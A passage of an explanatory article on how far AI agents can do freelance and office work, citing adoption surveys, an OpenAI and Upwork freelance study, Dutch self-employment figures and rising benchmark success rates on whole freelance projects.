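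An unreliable agent can do useful work if it is limited to a few steps at a time, because the small chance of error at each step has less opportunity to accumulate. A person who checks after every ten steps can also correct an error before the agent builds on it. However, somebody must be available to check, and the agent never does a whole assignment by itself.

The survey is now a year old, and firms may have loosened these limits as models improved. But it suggests why agents could be common in companies at the end of 2025 even though the best one passed so few of the freelance projects. Firms mostly used agents for short, restricted tasks rather than for whole projects.

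The latest adoption data are also more consistent with AI assisting workers than replacing them. *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work published by OpenAI and Upwork on 10 November 2026, reports that demand is shifting between types of freelance work, that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients therefore seem willing to pay people more for some work that involves AI. But both companies benefit from that conclusion, and there could be fewer jobs elsewhere even if some projects have larger budgets.

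Employment figures don't yet show whether AI is reducing freelance work. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language work in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. But self-employment also fell across the whole Dutch economy, mainly because of stricter checks on employers who wrongly treat staff as self-employed, and the national statistics office does not say whether AI contributed.

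Cognition showed its agent Devin completing a paid Upwork job in March 2024. The first measured success rate for whole freelance projects came in October 2025 and was 2.5%. General office work has no clear first unattended service, because the agents firms had in production at the end of 2025 mostly handed control back to a person within ten steps. By late November 2026, the best agent had reportedly passed 41.3% of the freelance projects, and no model had met Epoch's standard for its own staff. Suleyman's forecast still had three to nine months left to run.
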